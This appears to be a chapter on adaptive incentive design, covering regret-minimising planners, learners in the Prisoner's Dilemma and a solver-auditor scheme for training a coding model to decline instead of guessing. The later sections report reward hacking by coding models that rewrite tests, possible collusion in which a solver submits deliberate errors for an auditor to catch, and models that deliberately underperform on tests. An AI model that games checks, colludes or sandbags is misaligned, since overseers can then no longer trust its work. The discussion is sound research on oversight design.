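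Trying out different incentives means sometimes using bad ones. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, measure the resulting loss as regret, the sum over time of the squared distance between the agents' behaviour and what a fully informed planner would have achieved. Squaring makes large misses count for more. Their planner tries random incentives while it has too little information, and otherwise uses its best estimate. They prove that average regret per round falls to zero.

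Average regret may fall slowly. At the best setting, the proven upper bound on total regret after t rounds grows in proportion to t^(2/3) × log t. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million multiplies that bound by 200, so the bound on average regret falls only by a factor of five. In one simulation where the trial incentives varied too little, average regret barely fell over the whole run. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that agents respond immediately and do not affect one another.

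*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the last of these assumptions. Its agents share an environment that changes over time, such as air that carries pollution across borders, so what one agent does today alters the others' choices tomorrow. Average regret still falls to zero, and so does the average gap between the taxes the planner collects and the subsidies it pays out. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the environment becomes more complicated. Halving the upper limit on average regret takes about eight times as many rounds when one number describes the environment, and about 2,000 times as many when it takes five. That many rounds is feasible on a computer but not for a legislature that revises its drink-driving law every few years.

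### Two learners and a planner

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) tested an adaptive planner on two simple learners. Each learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and shifted towards whichever choice earned it more points. In the best-known game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each learner gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each learner therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

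A third program, the planner, saw both choices and could give or take away up to 3 points from each player. These points could raise the players' joint score only by changing what they learned. The planner therefore calculated how each reward would alter the learners' next adjustment, and chose accordingly. The table gives the probability that both players cooperated after 4,000 rounds, and after another 4,000 without the planner:

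| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After removing the planner | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, a player gains by defecting only if the other defects, so once both cooperate, neither has a reason to stop. This is why cooperation in Stag Hunt survived after the planner was gone, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed. The benefit of an ignition interlock similarly disappears when a mechanic removes it. Drink-driving is usually closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a driver who gains from a drunk trip gains regardless of what other drivers do. A strong enough norm against drink-driving could make it more like Stag Hunt.

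The planner also learned to reward cooperation at first, then switch to punishing defection once cooperation was common. By then hardly anyone defected, so it could maintain order while giving out almost no points. Kleiman and Kilmer's county similarly used only ten punishments to control 100 offenders.

In these runs the planner had exact information about the learners' expected scores. When it had to estimate them from play, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61 per cent, and the average adjustment per round rose from 0.77 points to 3.31. Each learner was also just a single number that set its probability of cooperating, so Baumann and colleagues left open whether the method would work on more complicated learners.

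### The solver and the auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied Becker's approach to language models. One model, the solver, receives a programming problem and either writes a program or declines. A second model, the auditor, reads the program and either writes a test that it should fail or stays silent. Ordinary training tends to reward convincing answers, including wrong ones, so the solver has something to gain from guessing. (An incentive here is just a reward that makes a behaviour more likely after training. Nobody needs to suppose that the model thinks about punishment.)

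Their theory is the inspection game with a cost for false alarms added. Let r be the auditor's reward for catching a faulty answer, k the cost of an audit and f the penalty for a false alarm. Let g be what the solver gains from a faulty answer and F what it loses if caught. At the mixed equilibrium:

share of sound answers = (r − k)/(r + f)

share of answers audited = g/F

With r at 1, k at 0.1 and f at 0.5, 60 per cent of answers are sound. If g is 0.5 and F is 2, the auditor checks a quarter of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty, F, halves the auditing but does not raise the share of sound answers, as Tsebelis would expect. Removing the penalty for false alarms, f, raises that share to 90 per cent, because the auditor no longer risks a penalty for flagging a sound answer.

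With fixed rewards, models in training can circle this equilibrium without reaching it, because more auditing leads to sounder answers, sounder answers lead to less auditing, and less auditing leads to more guessing. The designer would in any case prefer a different outcome, in which the solver gives sound answers and the auditor rarely checks. This isn't an equilibrium, since a solver that nobody audits gains by guessing. But models change gradually during training, so a designer who keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near that outcome.

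Agarwal and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to choose the rewards. The designer is now the gambler, as the driver in Rajasthan was when learning which roads were safe, and the slot machines are eight sets of rewards for the two models. In each of 80 rounds, the algorithm picked a set, trained each model on it for 75 steps, and scored both on fresh problems. It kept a running average score for each set, giving recent rounds more weight because the models were changing. It then drew a random number around each average, with a wider spread for sets it had tried less recently, and chose the set with the highest number for the next round.

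The solver and auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba that has 7 billion parameters. Before training, 61.9 per cent of the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs, which the paper calls hallucinations. After training with changing rewards, 28.6 per cent were. Three comparison models trained with fixed rewards finished between 59.8 and 62.2 per cent, so the adaptive scheme produced 52 per cent fewer wrong programs than the best of them. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent contest problems, its rate was 56.75 per cent, which is 32 per cent lower than the 84 per cent for a model trained on simple right-or-wrong rewards.

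### Mostly a lesson in when to decline

Very little of this improvement came from better programming. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every held-out problem, it failed 58 per cent, slightly less than the original 61.9 per cent. On LiveCodeBench it failed 85 per cent, the same as the untrained model. Judging from these figures, the solver seems to have declined to attempt about a third of the held-out problems and somewhat over a quarter of the LiveCodeBench ones.

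The solver mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. When forced to answer the problems it had declined, it was wrong 86 per cent of the time on the held-out set and 99 per cent on LiveCodeBench. This helps users who would otherwise have to find the errors. But the solver also completed fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and by the designer's own scoring it did worse there than the untrained model, because it declined so often.

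The reward tables suggest why the solver learned to decline under changing rewards but not under the main fixed scheme. The last column averages the solver's rewards over the 80 rounds, according to how often the algorithm chose each set:

| Outcome | Value to the designer | Solver's reward, fixed scheme | Solver's average reward, adaptive scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right program, not flagged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
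| Wrong program, caught | 0.5 | −1 | −1.02 |
| Declined | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Wrong program, not caught | −1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Under the fixed scheme, a wrong program that nobody caught earned the solver as much as declining. This did no harm while the auditor was active, but by the 46th round the auditor was staying silent 99.7 per cent of the time. From then on, the solver had almost nothing to lose by guessing.

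Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor stopped because the solver had improved, leaving too little to catch. That explanation, which matches the case of the officer at the empty roadblock, fits the figures poorly because about 60 per cent of the solver's held-out responses were still wrong at the end. The auditor's own rewards may be a better explanation. It gained 1 point for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a badly formed test, and lost nothing for staying silent, even when the program was wrong. An auditor that often wrote bad tests would therefore score best by staying silent.

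The scheme may not have needed to adapt at all. The algorithm's final estimates for the eight sets of rewards were almost identical, and it had used each set between 8 and 11 times, which is close to simple rotation. A fixed rota might have done as well, as might one fixed set that rewarded declining more than an uncaught error. A single fixed set is risky, though, because when the researchers trained a solver alone with a fixed reward of 0.1 for declining, it declined 97.5 per cent of the held-out problems. All the comparison models had constant rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from learning, from variety or from better average rewards.

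The main comparison also uses only one training run per method. The adaptive scheme requires more computation than training a solver alone, because the auditor must write tests and a computer must run them. A further comparison supports Maheshwari and colleagues' advice to change incentives slowly. With the same amount of training, changing the rewards 40 times worked better than changing them 80 or 160 times, probably because the models had longer to adjust before the algorithm evaluated the result.

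### Who checks the final check

Programming suits this method because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. A person or another model would have to judge an essay or a medical opinion, and training could teach the solver to please the judge rather than to be right. This is reward hacking, the machine version of Goodhart's law. Coding models have done it even with automatic tests, by exploiting or rewriting them.

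Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to approve its wrong answers, including wrong programs. They also cite evidence that a model that learns to exploit its rewards on coding tasks can later misbehave in other ways. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model will not interfere with the final check.

Where the final judgement is expensive, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending the judge every answer the auditor flags, along with a random sample of the rest. Neither model would know which answers were in the sample. If the sample were 5 per cent of the unflagged answers, each wrong answer would have at least a 5 per cent chance of reaching the judge, even if the auditor never flagged anything. With a perfect judge, a penalty of more than 20 times the gain from guessing would then be enough to deter guessing. The auditor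 could also lose points for unflagged errors found in the sample, so that it would have no incentive to stay silent. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tested this version.

### Agents who see the revision coming

If agents know that the designer will use their behaviour today to set tomorrow's rewards, they have a reason to change that behaviour. The best-known result is the ratchet effect, which New Zealand risked when it raised its breath-test target.

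Suppose a police team carries out 1,000 breath tests a year without strain and could do 1,300. It receives $10 for each test above a target of 1,000, and each extra test costs it $4 in effort. If the target stays at 1,000, the team gains $1,800 a year by doing 1,300 tests, so over five years it does 1,500 extra tests. Suppose instead that the target rises each year to match the team's best total so far. The 300 extra tests can then earn the bonus only once, so the team does them in only one of the five years, and the adaptive scheme produces a fifth as many extra tests as the fixed one. If missing a target brings a reprimand, the team will wait until the fifth year to do them.

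Foresight is not always harmful. Where a state extends an interlock for drivers who keep failing breath tests, a driver who expects this has more reason to stay sober. Factory A has a similar incentive. One more tonne of smoke today raises its next charge by $20 a tonne, or $160 a day on 8 tonnes, so if it thinks ahead it will emit a little less than 8. That is below the ideal, but the town is unlikely to object. Foresight causes problems when a scheme responds to good behaviour by asking for more of it.

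Agents can also adapt together. In one of the eight sets of rewards, the auditor earned 1.7 points for catching a wrong program and the solver lost 1. If the two models cooperated on a problem they could not solve, they would earn 0.1 points in total by having the solver decline, but 0.7 by having it submit a deliberate error for the auditor to catch. This would resemble breeding cobras to collect the bounty on them. Agarwal and colleagues report no such collusion, and each model trained only on its own reward. But solvers and auditors built from the same model might find it easier to coordinate than a driver and a policeman would.

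None of these experiments tested the ratchet effect. Baumann's learners followed their immediate rewards, and nothing in the solver's training favoured giving up points now to get more generous rewards later. More capable models might behave differently, since researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests.

### Promises, chance and vagueness

A designer can prevent the ratchet by promising not to change the target. If the police team believes that its target will stay at 1,000 for five years, it will do the extra tests every year. But the promise makes the scheme fixed for those five years, whatever else the team learns to do in that time. As a compromise, the designer can base each district's target on what other districts achieve, so that a team's hard work does not raise its own target. This works unless the districts agree to hold back.

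The designer may also be unable to keep the promise, like the commander who is tempted to close a quiet roadblock. Agarwal and colleagues cite economic research on tax audits that found that having a separately paid supervisor do the checks can restore commitment. The supervisor keeps checking because they are paid to, but offenders then have another person to bribe.

Random checks stop people from limiting their good behavior to times when they expect to be watched, as American counties did when they knew which days the air monitors would run. But random checks do nothing about the ratchet, because the team knows that a high total will raise its target no matter which of its shifts an inspector visits.

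Deliberate vagueness about how the scheme will change could make the team less likely to hold back, since it would not know whether a good year would count against it. But vagueness could backfire if the team expects the worst, and its effect wears off, as British drivers' fear of the breath test did after 1967. Trained models adapt to the rules even if nobody explains them, because training reinforces whatever earns points.
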